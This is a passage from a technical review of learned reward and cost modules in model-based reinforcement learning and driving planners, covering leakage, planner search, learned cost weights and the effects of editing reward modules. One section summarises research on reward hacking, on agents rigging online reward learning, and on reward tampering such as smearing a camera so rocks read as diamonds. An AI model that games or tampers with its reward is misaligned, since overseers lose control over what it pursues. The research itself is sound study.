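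Concept bottleneck models provide a more direct comparison of joint and staged training. In sequential training, the final predictor learns from the outputs of a finished concept predictor, while in independent training it learns from the true concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* reports the same error for joint and sequential training on arthritis severity (0.418), and a slightly higher one for independent training (0.435). On bird species, joint training was clearly better, with 19.9% errors against 24.3% for sequential and 24.0% for independent training. However, joint training may make the concepts less accurate. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) explains that the final predictor can reshape the concept probabilities to improve its own accuracy, which adds information the concepts shouldn't contain, known as leakage. Sequential training prevents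 this reshaping, but *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) notes that researchers later found leakage there too. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) proposes an information-theoretic measure of leakage, and says that yes-or-no concepts reduce it without eliminating it. *Learn to explain yourself, when you can* (2022) combines yes-or-no concepts with independent training, which it says prevents leakage entirely. The closest equivalent in a planner would be to train the value function on observed rewards instead of the module's predictions. DreamerV3 does a little of this by adding a value loss on recorded rewards, at 0.3 times the weight of the loss on imagined ones.

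### Blocking gradients for some examples only

An ordinary stop-gradient blocks the same gradients for every training example. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a method that makes the blocking depend on the example. For each data point $i$ and each connection $e$ in the network, the designer can choose a number $\alpha_e^i$, and backpropagation multiplies the gradient through that connection by this number. In most of the paper's applications, these numbers are 0 or 1. The designer can therefore restrict the updates from chosen examples to one region of the network.

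Stopping gradients selectively could help separate the different things a reward map stores. CALVIN's reward map, for example, had high values at unexplored cells before the target came into view. A designer could give the map two channels and let the expert's moves update one while the target is hidden and the other once the target is visible. The second channel would then be a better candidate for the true reward.

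But routing controls only which examples a channel learns from. If the only loss is still on the expert's moves, the second channel could contain wall penalties or shaping as easily as before, so it would need a reward loss as well.

### The agent chooses the training data

Stop-gradients can't prevent an agent's behavior from affecting its reward module, because that influence passes through the environment. The module learns only from situations in its data, and in most of these systems the agent collects the data itself. DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 do this by following their current policies, and TD-MPC2 by planning with its current model. The predicted rewards influence how the agent behaves and therefore what data it collects next, and training on that data changes the predicted rewards.

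The data for training a reward module can be very uneven. In Minecraft, DreamerV3 received a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, once per episode. Even at the end of training, it collected a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes, or about one in 250. It collected none at the start, so a module that predicted no reward for diamonds would have fitted the early data perfectly.

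Training on old data provides some protection. DreamerV3 trains on random samples from a store of up to 5 million past steps, so a recent change in behavior doesn't immediately remove earlier situations from the training data. Its policy also chooses actions uniformly at random 1% of the time and receives a bonus for varied behavior. The largest TD-MPC2 agents learn from a fixed collection of 545 million steps, recorded by 240 agents at every level of skill. A fixed collection prevents an agent's behavior from changing its training data, but it also rules out learning from new experience.

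Adding rare successes to the data can also bias the transition model. Half of the recordings used to train Dreamer 4's policy and reward module show a player completing one of the tasks, and the other half are a uniform sample. If an action succeeds 10% of the time in the uniform sample, it succeeds 55% of the time in the mixture. A transition model trained on the mixture would greatly overestimate the action's chance of success, and even a correct reward module would then predict rewards for successes that rarely happen. Hafner and colleagues therefore train the video predictions in this phase only on the uniform half, "to avoid optimistic generations".

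The most direct remedy is to keep collecting observed rewards as the behavior changes. These labels are correct whatever the module predicted. As in MuZero, though, they mostly correct reward predictions that are too high, so the agent also needs exploration or other data, like the random transitions that slightly helped value prediction networks.

### Search finds what the module overrates

The third way to lose the meaning requires no change to the module. As with MuZero, a search for high predicted rewards tends to select actions that the module overrates.

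TD-MPC2 shows why blocking gradients doesn't prevent this. Before each move, it does the following:

1. It samples many action sequences from a normal distribution, and adds some that its policy suggests.
2. It predicts the latent states for each sequence and adds up the predicted rewards and the value of the last state.
3. It shifts the distribution towards the sequences with the highest totals.
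4. It repeats these steps several times, then performs the first action of a sampled sequence.

No gradient passes through this search, but it still selects for high predictions, as a gradient-based planner would. In the apple example, a sequence that led the model to predict the latent state $(3, 0)$ would get a reward of 3, although no apple has that code. TD-MPC2's latent states can't take that value because the network divides each one into groups of numbers between 0 and 1, with each group adding up to 1. Hansen and colleagues introduced this to keep training stable, but it also limits how extreme a predicted state can be.

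DreamerV3's reward output has much looser limits. The module assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible rewards, from about −485 million to 485 million, and predicts their probability-weighted average. This allows one design to handle tasks with very different rewards. But if the probability of the top value were too high by one in a million, it would add about 485 to the prediction, in a game where a milestone gives a reward of 1. The paper doesn't report such a case, but it describes a milder one, in which a reward module with random starting weights could predict large rewards that delayed learning. Hafner and colleagues solved this by setting the output layer's weights to zero at the start, which makes every initial prediction zero.

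Rewards learned from people are even easier to exploit, because correct labels are scarce. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict reward from human judgments and used its predictions to train agents on nine games. The agents beat an imitation method in seven games and exceeded human performance in two. The researchers also found cases of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high learned reward without doing what people wanted.

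Dreamer 4 can't correct an overrated action by trying it, because it never interacts with the game during training. Instead, its training limits exploitation by penalizing the policy for moving away from a frozen copy that imitates the recorded players, and by starting every imagined sequence from a recorded situation. The policy update also depends only on whether an imagined outcome was better or worse than expected, not by how much. An imagined reward of 1,000 therefore changes the policy no more than a reward of 1 would, though a false reward still pushes it in the wrong direction. The improvement in real Minecraft suggests that these measures were sufficient for policies close to human play, but the experiments don't show how much each one contributed.

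Another possible remedy is pessimism, which means training several reward modules separately and using the lowest prediction. Suppose three modules all output 1 for an apple, but output 5, 1 and 0 for an unfamiliar object. An agent that uses the average prefers the unfamiliar object, which scores 2. An agent that uses the lowest prediction gives that object 0 and takes the apple. The method fails if all three modules make the same mistake, which is more likely when they share an encoder and training data.

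TD-MPC2 applies this idea to values. It has five value networks and sets the value target using the lower output of two chosen at random. Hansen and colleagues found that their design choices, including the number of value networks, contributed to performance. But the agent has only one reward module, so this pessimism doesn't apply to the rewards inside the planning horizon.

### When the agent can influence its own reward

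In the cases so far, the agent has affected its reward module only as a side effect, but a more capable agent might do so deliberately. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) shows that agents that learn a reward function while optimizing it may manipulate the learning process, refuse to learn, or choose actions that are worse under every reward function they consider possible.

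Suppose a robot doesn't know whether to collect apples or stones, and it can ask one of two people. The first would say apples and the second would say stones, which are easier to collect. If the answer determines what the robot is rewarded for, the robot has a reason to ask the second person. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the agent can't steer it towards an easier reward. They call it uninfluenceable if it works by learning facts about the environment, such as what the robot's owner already wants. They proved that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the reverse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough.

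Training on a game's own score is nearly uninfluenceable. The agent affects which rewards it observes, but not what the rules award for a given move. Human labels are less secure, because the agent's behavior may affect who gives them or what the labeler sees.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways of tampering. An agent can change the reward function, including the feedback that trains it, or it can change the information the function receives. They exclude cases where an agent exploits a badly designed reward, so a search that finds an overrated state isn't tampering. They draw the causal links between an agent's decisions and its rewards. If no path leads from a decision through some part of the world to a reward, the agent can't gain reward by influencing that part, although the existence of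 a path doesn't prove that it can.

One remedy they analyze is for the agent to judge future outcomes by its current reward function. The planners in the table already do something similar, since they score every imagined step with the present reward module and don't predict how later training will change it. A plan therefore doesn't score higher if it would cause the future reward module to give higher rewards.

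A stop-gradient doesn't prevent the reward module from learning from tampering that has already worked, because the false information comes through the only loss allowed to change the module. In Everitt and colleagues' example, an agent earns 1 for each diamond in a goal area and loses 1 for each rock. Suppose it accidentally smears its camera, so that a rock in the area registers as a diamond. The observed reward rises by 2, and the reward loss trains the module to predict this increase the next time. The planner can then choose to smear the camera. Everitt and colleagues suggest that feedback on hypothetical situations could reduce the agent's influence over what people teach it, since people can judge a situation that the agent hasn't had the chance to alter.

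## What do learned cost functions in driving and robot control come to mean?

Planners for cars and drones usually minimize a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed. In many of them, engineers write the cost as a list of terms with names, such as the squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit, and training adjusts only the weights:

$$C(\tau) = \sum_i w_i\, c_i(\tau)$$

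Here $\tau$ is a planned trajectory and each $c_i$ measures one property of it. A value iteration network can assign any number to any cell of its reward map, but this cost function may have to use the same weights, fewer than ten of them, on every street the car drives on.

The prediction test is harder to apply here than in games, where researchers can compare the module's output with the game's score. Most of these systems imitate recorded human driving, and nobody knows a human driver's true weights.

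### Passing gradients through an optimizer

Suppose a car is moving at 10 m/s on a road with a limit of 15. A planner chooses its next speed $v$ by minimizing the sum of a speed term and a comfort term:

$$C(v) = w_s (v-15)^2 + w_c (v-10)^2$$

If both weights are 1, the best speed is 12.5. A human driver in the same situation chose 14, so training should adjust the weights to match. The gradient doesn't have to retrace the search that found 12.5. At the minimum, the slope of $C$ is zero, and it must stay zero when the weights change slightly. Differentiating that condition gives

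$$\frac{dv^*}{dw_s} = -\frac{\partial^2 C/\partial v\,\partial w_s}{\partial^2 C/\partial v^2} = \frac{15 - v^*}{w_s + w_c} = 1.25,$$

so raising $w_s$ by 0.1 raises the speed by about 0.12. The planner matches the driver once $w_s$ is four times $w_c$, and any pair of weights in that ratio fits equally well.

Amos, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control*, do the same for whole trajectories in model predictive control. The steps of a trajectory depend on each other through the dynamics, so the conditions for a minimum also contain a multiplier $\lambda$ for each step. If the costs are quadratic and the dynamics linear, these conditions form a set of linear equations with some matrix $K$. The gradient of a training loss $\ell$ comes from solving the same equations again with a different right-hand side:

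$$K \begin{bmatrix} \tau^* \\ \lambda^* \end{bmatrix} = -\begin{bmatrix} c \\ f \end{bmatrix}, \qquad K \begin{bmatrix} d_\tau \\ d_\lambda \end{bmatrix} = -\begin{bmatrix} \nabla_{\tau^*}\ell \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $c$ and $f$ are the constant parts of the cost's slope and of the dynamics, and $d_\tau$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $c$. The gradients for the other parameters follow from $d_\tau$, $d_\lambda$ and the solution. For nonlinear problems, the solver makes a series of quadratic approximations, and the last one gives the exact gradient if the solver has converged. If it hasn't, which is common when a neural network models the dynamics, the gradient is usually wrong. A control at its limit also passes no gradient back, so when a plan brakes as hard as the car can, no gradient reaches the weights through the braking.

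The experiments varied which parts the controller had to learn. In the simplest experiment, the learner was given the expert's cost and had to infer linear dynamics from the expert's plans. It recovered the true dynamics and imitated the expert perfectly from four of eight random starts. In the other four runs, it got stuck with dynamics far from the true ones.

On two standard tasks, swinging a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, the learner saw only the expert's controls and had to infer the dynamics, the cost or both. Amos and colleagues report that it recovered the true cost and dynamics in many cases. This is the best prediction test in this part of the literature, because the researchers had built the expert and knew its cost. But the conditions were favorable. The unknown dynamics were three or four physical quantities such as mass and length. The cost was a weighted distance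 to a goal state, and the expert planned with the same formulas as the learner.

When the expert's pendulum also had damping and wind, which the learner's formulas lacked, fitting the learner's dynamics to observed movements predicted the next state slightly better, but fitting them to the expert's controls imitated the expert better. The cost function was fixed in this test, so only the dynamics could be adjusted to compensate for the missing forces.

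### Learned weights in two driving systems

*Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes DIPP, which learned from about 10,000 scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. A neural network forecasts where nearby road users will go, and an optimizer then plans five seconds of driving. The optimizer minimizes a cost equal to half the sum of the squares of nine weighted terms. The researchers fixed the weights for red lights and safe distance at 10 and let training adjust the other seven. The last column below shows each term's influence after training as a multiple of its influence before, which is the square of the factor by which its weight changed.

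| Term | Hand-tuned weight | Learned weight | Change in influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.1 | 0.055 | × 0.30 |
| Acceleration | 0.5 | 0.29 | × 0.34 |
| Jerk (change in acceleration) | 0.1 | 0.13 | × 1.69 |
| Steering angle | 0.01 | 0.014 | × 1.96 |
| Steering rate | 0.5 | 0.46 | × 0.85 |
| Distance from lane center | 0.5 | 0.31 | × 0.38 |
| Heading relative to lane | 5 | 3.23 | × 0.42 |
| Red lights | 10 | 10 | × 1 |
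| Safe distance | 10 | 10 | × 1 |

The learned weights reduced the average position error of the plans from 1.83 to 1.58 meters, and failures in simulation fell from 13% to 5%. Huang and colleagues call the weights generally reasonable from a human driver's viewpoint. But they warn that the weights partly balance terms of different sizes to help the optimizer, so the weights may not reflect what human drivers care about and are unsuitable for other systems. One likely reason the weights would not transfer is that the optimizer ran for only two rounds per plan in training but for up to 50 in testing, so training favored weights that gave good plans after two rounds.

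The table also shows that a term's relative influence can change even when its weight is frozen. The weight for safe distance stayed at 10, but staying near the lane center lost 62% of its influence, so safe distance now counts 2.6 times as much relative to it as before. Here the balance moved towards safety, but the design doesn't guarantee this.

*DiffStack* (Karkus, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2022) tuned a similar cost on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore. It kept the collision weight at 5. Training lowered the weight for control effort from 1.00 to 0.63 and raised the weights for reaching the goal (0.50 to 0.68), staying near the lane center (0.30 to 0.36) and following the lane's direction (0.30 to 0.43). The plan's squared distance from the human's path fell from 0.38 to 0.32 square meters. The standard error of every weight was at most 0.01 across five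 training runs, but all five started from the same hand-tuned weights, so their agreement doesn't show that training would reach similar weights from a different starting point.

The way this experiment defined the goal also explains the larger goal weight. The goal was the place the recorded car had reached at the end of the three-second plan, so a planner that gives that place more weight will end up closer to the human's path, whatever the driver was trying to do. The weight of 0.68 therefore doesn't measure the importance drivers attach to their destination.

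### What happens to the forecasts

The cost of a near miss depends on where the planner expects the other car to be, so the weights can't be interpreted apart from the forecasts. Training the forecasts through the planner generally improves the driving:

| | Data | Measure | Trained separately | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIPP | Waymo | Position error after 5 seconds | 3.466 m | 3.335 m |
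| DIPP | Waymo | Collisions in 100 simulated scenes | 7 | 5 |
| DiffStack | nuScenes | Cost of the plan, relative to planning without a forecast | −0.0161 | −0.0186 |
| DTPP | nuPlan | Simulator's driving score, with other cars reacting | 0.819 | 0.898 |

*DTPP* (Huang, Karkus and colleagues, 2023) searches a tree of possible maneuvers and forecasts how other road users would respond to each. Its separately trained version used the same planner, but the forecaster and learned cost had not been trained together. DiffStack's comparison changed only how the forecaster was trained and kept the cost weights fixed. DIPP's gains are small, and a difference of two collisions in 100 scenes could easily be due to chance.

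The forecasts can change in ways that ordinary accuracy measures don't capture. In one example, DIPP forecast that a cyclist would move in front of the car and planned to slow down, as the human driver had, but the cyclist never moved over. Huang and colleagues compare the forecasts to a "driver's belief" about other road users rather than an exact account of their movements. On average, though, DIPP's forecasts were slightly more accurate than separately trained ones (0.740 against 0.766 meters of error).

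A cautious forecast has the same effect as a larger safety weight. Suppose the safety term is the square of how far the car's distance from a cyclist falls short of 10 meters. If the cyclist will really be 8 meters away, the term is 4, but a forecast of 6 meters makes it 16, as if a weight inside the square had doubled. This is an example of how a change in the transition model can have the same effect as a change in the reward. If an engineer later replaced the forecaster with a neutral one, the same weights would produce a less cautious car.

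DiffStack shows that the effect depends on how the plan is scored. In its main experiment, the loss scored each plan with the fixed cost and the other cars' recorded movements, so forecasts lowered the loss only if they led to plans that were good in reality. Average forecast error stayed about the same (1.27 meters against 1.32). Karkus and colleagues then shifted all the forecaster's training targets by one meter. Ordinary training on these targets gave an error of 3.64 meters, and the planner did worse than with no forecast. Adding the planning losses reduced the error to 2.01 meters and restored most of the planner's performance. A cost with a fixed meaning can therefore help correct errors in the modules around it.

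Training on planning alone keeps forecasts realistic only in the properties that the planning cost uses. When the forecasting loss was dropped, the most likely forecasts remained accurate to 1.37 meters, but the forecast probabilities became very poor. The planning cost does not depend on how spread out a forecast is, so nothing in training kept the spread realistic.

Versions of DTPP that planned better were worse at forecasting how other road users would move. Removing five learned cost features lowered the driving score from 0.898 to 0.797, but it also lowered the forecast error after three seconds from 0.68 to 0.58 meters. Part of this could come from how the error is measured. DTPP forecasts how others would respond to its own plan, while the recordings show how they responded to the human's driving, so even a correct forecast can differ from the recording.

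### Costs without names

In DTPP, a network computes five unnamed features from the positions, headings and speeds of other road users relative to the car. The planner adds these features to four terms for comfort and speed and a hand-written collision term, and another network sets all ten weights for each scene. The unnamed features contributed more to the score than the collision term did, since removing that term lowered the score only to 0.865. Huang and colleagues tested how much the features help but not what they represent. The features could duplicate the collision term, partly cancel it, or encode something else that distinguishes human plans from the alternatives.

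*End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes a system, first presented in 2019, that goes further and learns the whole cost freely. It converts laser scans and a road map into a cost for every position around the car at seven moments over the next three seconds, about two million values in all. The planner samples many trajectories, adds up the costs along each one and picks the one with the lowest total.

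No data exist for what the costs should be. Training instead compares the human's path with sampled alternatives and pushes up the cost of any alternative that isn't sufficiently worse. At each moment, the loss for one alternative is

$$\max\big(0,\ \hat c - c + d + \gamma\big),$$

where $\hat c$ is the cost of the human's position, $c$ that of the alternative, $d$ the distance between them, and $\gamma$ a fixed penalty if the alternative breaks a traffic rule or hits something. An empty lane 3.5 meters to the side must therefore cost at least 3.5 more than the human's lane, even if it is just as safe. The learned cost mixes danger with distance from what one driver happened to do. Adding a constant to the whole map for one moment changes neither the plan nor the loss, and Zeng and colleagues limited the costs to between −1000 and 1000 partly to stop them from shifting arbitrarily.

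The learned planner collided with another vehicle within three seconds in 0.78% of test cases, compared with 2.21% for the same sampler with a hand-designed cost. The hand-designed cost was crude, with one value for drivable road, one for detected objects and one for everything else. Removing the penalty $\gamma$, which encodes hand-written rules, from the training loss raised the learned planner's collision rate to 1.40%, so much of its safety came from those rules.

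The paper checks the object detections and motion forecasts against labelled data, but checks the cost only by plotting it for a few scenes. The low-cost regions in those plots look sensible, for instance in heavy traffic. But the cost and the detections come from separate branches of the network, and nothing forces them to agree. The network could detect a parked van and still give the van's position a low cost. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by using the forecast of what will occupy each place directly as a planning cost. Its planner imitated people better than earlier planners did and produced much safer trajectories.

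Reinforcement learning can also train the cost, as *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues, 2023) did for drone racing. A network receives information about the next two gates and outputs the coefficients of a quadratic cost on the drone's state and controls. An optimizer with a known model of the drone then plans the flight. The reward is 10 for passing a gate and −10 for a crash, with smaller amounts for progress and for avoiding fast rotation. The drone reached 21 m/s in real flights. On a simulated vertical course with a strong gust of wind, the controller succeeded in 83% of runs, against 6.5% for an ordinary neural network controller. Neither had been trained with this wind.

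The coefficients have names such as velocity, which identify the quantity each one multiplies but don't explain why that quantity matters. The reward has no velocity term. Romero and colleagues examined the learned costs and found a relationship between them and the curvature of the agent's learned value function. This fits the design, because the planner's horizon is short and its cost has to include information about gates beyond that horizon. The learned cost is therefore closer to a value than to the reward of a single step.

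### What a fixed formula guarantees

Using named terms with positive weights rules out many false costs in advance. If each term is a squared error, the cost can never reward the controller for being off target, whereas the modified costs in Gros and Zanon's theorem can. The weights also can't produce a different cost map for each scene unless another network sets them, as in DTPP.

A fixed formula gives edits a guaranteed direction too. Write the cost as $w f + g$, where $f$ is one term and $g$ is everything else. Let $x_1$ be the best plan at weight $w_1$ and $x_2$ the best plan at a larger weight $w_2$. Each is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

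$$w_1 f(x_1) + g(x_1) \le w_1 f(x_2) + g(x_2), \qquad w_2 f(x_2) + g(x_2) \le w_2 f(x_1) + g(x_1)$$

Adding these gives $(w_2 - w_1)\big(f(x_2) - f(x_1)\big) \le 0$, so raising a weight never increases $f$, the term it multiplies. Someone who wants a smoother ride can raise the weight on jerk knowing that the plan won't have more jerk, even if every other weight is wrong. The proof assumes that the optimizer finds the true minimum. It applies only to the model's predictions, not to actual driving, and it doesn't establish how large the change will be. The same argument applies to a single cell of a free cost map, but the network produces a new map for every scene, so no cell has a lasting value to edit.

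### How a weight can still compensate

Even a single weight can absorb the effect of something the cost formula leaves out. Suppose the car from the earlier example is again moving at 10 m/s where the limit is 15, but the human driver speeds up only to 11 because of fog. The cost has no term for fog, so training matches the driver by making the comfort weight four times the speed weight. If the same car then enters the road at 20 m/s, those weights make 19 its best next speed, although a driver in fog would brake. The comfort weight reproduced the driver's caution when the car was below the limit, but it discourages braking when the car is going too fast.

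Some researchers use this kind of compensation deliberately. Amos and colleagues describe a 2017 method by Tamar and others that learns an extra cost term so that a short-horizon controller behaves like a longer-horizon one. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (Hartmann and Naghizadeh, 2026) describes a 2025 method by Rickenbach and colleagues that trains a short-horizon controller to imitate a long-horizon one.

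Hartmann and Naghizadeh also found unwanted compensation in their own system. They took a driving network trained by reinforcement learning, replaced its last layer with an optimizer, and trained the result to imitate the original. The optimizer had constraints against leaving the road and hitting other vehicles. Because a plan sometimes can't satisfy every constraint, the optimizer could violate them at a penalty of 100 per unit of violation. The network learned weights on its ordinary driving terms that totaled about 825, which outweighed the penalty and softened the constraints.

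For example, suppose the road ends at position 0, a tracking term $\tfrac{1}{2}w(p-1)^2$ pulls the car towards position 1, and the penalty for leaving the road is 100 per unit of distance. At the edge, moving outwards reduces the tracking term at a rate of $w$ per unit. The penalty keeps the car on the road when $w = 50$, but when $w = 825$, the car leaves the road and stops at 0.88 under the same penalty.

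Their remedy was to make the weights add up to a fixed sum and set the price to the same amount. They compared versions on 250 simulated scenes, with one training run each:

| Version | Collisions and road departures per vehicle |
|---|---|
| No constraints | 0.045 |
| Constraints, free weights | 0.110 |
| Constraints, fixed-sum weights | 0.158 |
| Constraints, fixed-sum weights, adjustable importance for each time step | 0.050 |

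Fixing the sum kept the constraints close to strict, but at first it made the driving worse because the network could no longer give some moments of the plan more weight than others. The last version restored that freedom by scaling the driving terms and the constraint penalty together, which kept their ratio the same. On Waymo scenes that neither network had trained on, the constrained system built from the larger of the two original networks had 0.046 failures per vehicle, compared with 0.059 for the original. This is good evidence that designers can preserve the meaning of a constraint without losing performance, provided they control the ratio between weights as well as the weights themselves.

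The remedy doesn't give every driving term a fixed meaning. The network also sets the targets for the car's sideways position, heading, speed and steering angle, so the speed term penalizes departures from a speed that the network set for that moment. The network can make the car slow down for a junction by lowering the target speed without changing the weight on speed. Hartmann and Naghizadeh report the sum of the weights, but not the individual weights or targets.

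## Does the reward module decide what the agent does?

In most agents with a reward module, past training affects actions through some route that bypasses the module, such as the target speeds in Hartmann and Naghizadeh's driving network. If an agent relies on such a route, its module can predict rewards perfectly and still have little influence on its actions, and editing the module may not change the agent's behavior.

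### A final layer that also sees the map

The final layers of a value iteration network can bypass the plan if they also receive the observation. Suppose they score each action by adding the two sources:

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + B_a(\text{observation})$$

In the top cell of the corridor from the first section, the planner assigns a value of 0.81 to "down" and 0 to "up". Suppose the experts in the training data always walked down, and the final layers learned to add 3 to the score for "down" whatever the planner computes. The agent then goes down with 98% probability.

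If the reward of 1 moves from the bottom exit to the top, the planner correctly values "up" at 1 and "down" at 0.81 (because the agent could still turn back). For an agent that used only the planner's values, the probability of going down would fall from 69% to 45%. With the extra 3, it falls only from 98% to 94%.

In the main grid-world experiments of Tamar and colleagues, the final layer received only the planner's values, so it couldn't choose actions using information that bypassed the planner. Designs that allow this are for tasks where the planner can't represent everything the agent needs to know.

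### A policy prior that has absorbed past searches

MuZero trains its policy prior on the results of its own searches, a loop usually called *expert iteration*. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) explains that each search improves on the network's own choices, and the sharper prior then focuses later searches. Because predicted rewards influenced the earlier searches, the prior reflects which actions those rewards favored.

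A sharp prior can keep the search from responding to an edit to the reward module. Suppose the prior gives action $a$ a probability of 99% and action $b$ 1%, and the edit makes $b$ better. This can affect the search's estimate of $b$ only once the search tries $b$. If the search scales its estimates to between 0 and 1, counts an untried action as 0 and currently estimates $a$ at 0.5, then MuZero's selection formula with $c = 1.25$ first selects $b$ after about 1,800 simulations. MuZero runs far fewer than that per move, 50 in Atari games and 800 in board games.

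Penalizing $a$ works better than rewarding $b$, because the search visits $a$ constantly and the estimate for $a$ falls. But even if that estimate drops to 0, the search needs about 100 simulations before it tries $b$, so the Atari agent would still never try it. Training adds random noise to the prior, which sometimes makes the search try neglected actions, but agents usually play without this noise after training.

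### A value that remembers the old reward

Most planners look only a few steps ahead and add a stored value for everything later. With a look-ahead of three steps and a discount factor of 0.9, the score of a plan is

$$\hat r_1 + 0.9\,\hat r_2 + 0.81\,\hat r_3 + 0.729\,V(z_3).$$

Editing a reward changes this score immediately only if the reward lies within those three steps. Suppose an agent stands at a junction and has to move at every step. An exit two moves to the right gives a reward of 2, and a goal six moves to the left gives 10. Both end the episode. The cell three moves to the left has a stored value of 8.1, because the goal is three moves further on. Going left therefore scores 0.729 × 8.1 = 5.9 and going right scores 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the agent correctly goes left.

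An editor now sets the reward for the goal to 0, which makes the exit the best choice. The goal is beyond the look-ahead, so the planner still uses the stored value of 8.1, and going left still scores 5.9. Tripling the exit's reward to 6 wouldn't help, since the exit would then score only 0.9 × 6 = 5.4.

When the agent gets close enough for its look-ahead to reach the goal, the planner correctly computes that entering the goal is worth nothing. But the cells just before the goal still have high stored values, so plans that end in one of them score between 6.6 and 7.3. The agent therefore moves back and forth near the goal forever, without entering it or going back to the exit.

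Recomputing the stored values with the edited rewards eventually fixes this. If the agent updates every cell together using the same three-step look-ahead, it takes five rounds before it chooses the exit at the junction. Outdated values persist until then because each cell's new value is computed from the old value of a nearby cell.

### An actor that never consults the reward

In DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4, predicted rewards train the network that chooses actions (the actor) but are not used when it acts. Editing the reward module therefore doesn't change the agent's behavior until someone retrains the actor.

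After someone edits the reward module, whether training helps depends on where the training rewards come from. The task's real reward may have changed to match the edit, or the editor may have changed only the module.

| | Immediately after the edit | Training resumes, real reward unchanged | Training resumes, real reward also changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration network trained on expert moves | Actions change as far as the final layers follow the plan | The old expert moves pull behavior back | The same, until there are new demonstrations |
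| MuZero | Actions change if the search reaches the edited rewards and they outweigh the stored values | Observed rewards undo the edit | The module, the values and the prior adapt |
| DreamerV3 | No change | Observed rewards undo the edit | The module adapts, then the actor |
| Dreamer 4, with its world model and reward module frozen | No change | The actor adapts to the edited reward | The same |

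Freezing MuZero's reward module would not be enough to make an edit to it last, because the value targets also include observed rewards, which would keep training the agent towards the old goal. An editor would also have to change the rewards in the recorded data, so that the value network learned from the new ones. Dreamer 4 is easier to redirect in this respect, although its penalty for departing from recorded human play limits how much the actor's behaviour can change.

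### How much MuZero's search contributes

If a MuZero agent plays almost as well without its search, its predicted rewards can't be essential when it chooses an action. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2020) measured how well MuZero plays without search on eight tasks: two Atari games, Minipacman (a simplified Ms. Pacman), Sokoban, 9 × 9 Go, and three tasks that involve controlling a simulated body.

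MuZero uses its search to compute targets for training the prior, to choose actions while collecting training data, and to choose actions at test time. The researchers switched these three uses on separately. A one-step look-ahead computed the targets when the search didn't, and the agent sampled actions from the prior when the search didn't choose them. The scores below are medians, scaled so that an untrained agent scores 0 and the full agent 100.

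| Where the agent used deep search | Score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7 |
| Collecting data | 66.7 |
| Computing training targets | 68.5 |
| Both uses in training | 90.3 |
| Both uses in training, and at test time | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. Without search at test time, the trained prior kept about 90% of the full agent's score overall, though the figure varied greatly by task. It was 100% in the Atari game Hero, 97% in Minipacman and 88% in Sokoban, but only 56% in Go and 33% in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a double pendulum. In Go, the win rate against a strong amateur-level program fell from 72% to 40%.

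These results show that an agent can act well without using its reward output, but not that it would ignore an edit to the reward. After training, the search and the prior usually lead to the same action, so removing the search changes little. Editing the reward could make them lead to different actions, but Hamrick and colleagues did not test this.

The paper's most relevant experiment replaced MuZero's search with a breadth-first one, which tries every action in turn without using the prior and picks the one with the highest value found. Performance collapsed with any amount of this search, even when it used the real environment as its model, so that every reward and transition was correct and the value function was the only learned part. In Sokoban, looking at each of the five possible actions once and choosing the best was much worse than following the prior. The paper attributes this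 to the value function being less accurate after actions the agent rarely takes. Choosing the highest value found would also favor overestimates.

So correct rewards didn't make up for the agent's incorrect stored values. This fits what He and colleagues found when they left the prior out of MuZero's search, but here errors in the reward predictions can't explain the result. This result is the best available evidence that the value function can matter more than the reward module in a planner with a short look-ahead.

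Other results from the study point the same way. Agents trained with trees only two steps deep still did reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. At that depth, a plan's score contains two predicted rewards and a stored value, and in Go the rewards are zero until the game ends. Extra search didn't generally make up for a weak prior and value function either. Raising the number of simulations to 625 left the median score 4.7 points below the normal agent's. With the real environment as the model, extra search raised it by only about 2 points, although the score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled. (The researchers note that the real game gives the search information the agent can't see, such as when ghosts will become dangerous again.)

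Search at test time can still be valuable, particularly in two-player games. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a training method called KLENT and reports that its agents get stronger as they run more simulations per move, compared with playing directly from the policy network. But if the only reward is the result of the game, a search that stops before the game ends scores moves entirely by stored values, so even a large benefit from search wouldn't show that the agent uses a reward module.

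### The dispute over explicit objectives

These routes matter to a wider argument about whether people should build agents around an explicit objective. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, argues that they should. Designing an objective is easier than programming a complete behavior, he writes, and more robust, because an agent can find new ways to meet its objective when conditions change. In his design, the fixed intrinsic cost and the trainable critic each consist of several terms:

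$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, \text{IC}_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, \text{TC}_j(s)$$

Here $\text{IC}_i$ are the intrinsic terms and $\text{TC}_j$ are the critic's terms. A module called the configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ for each task.

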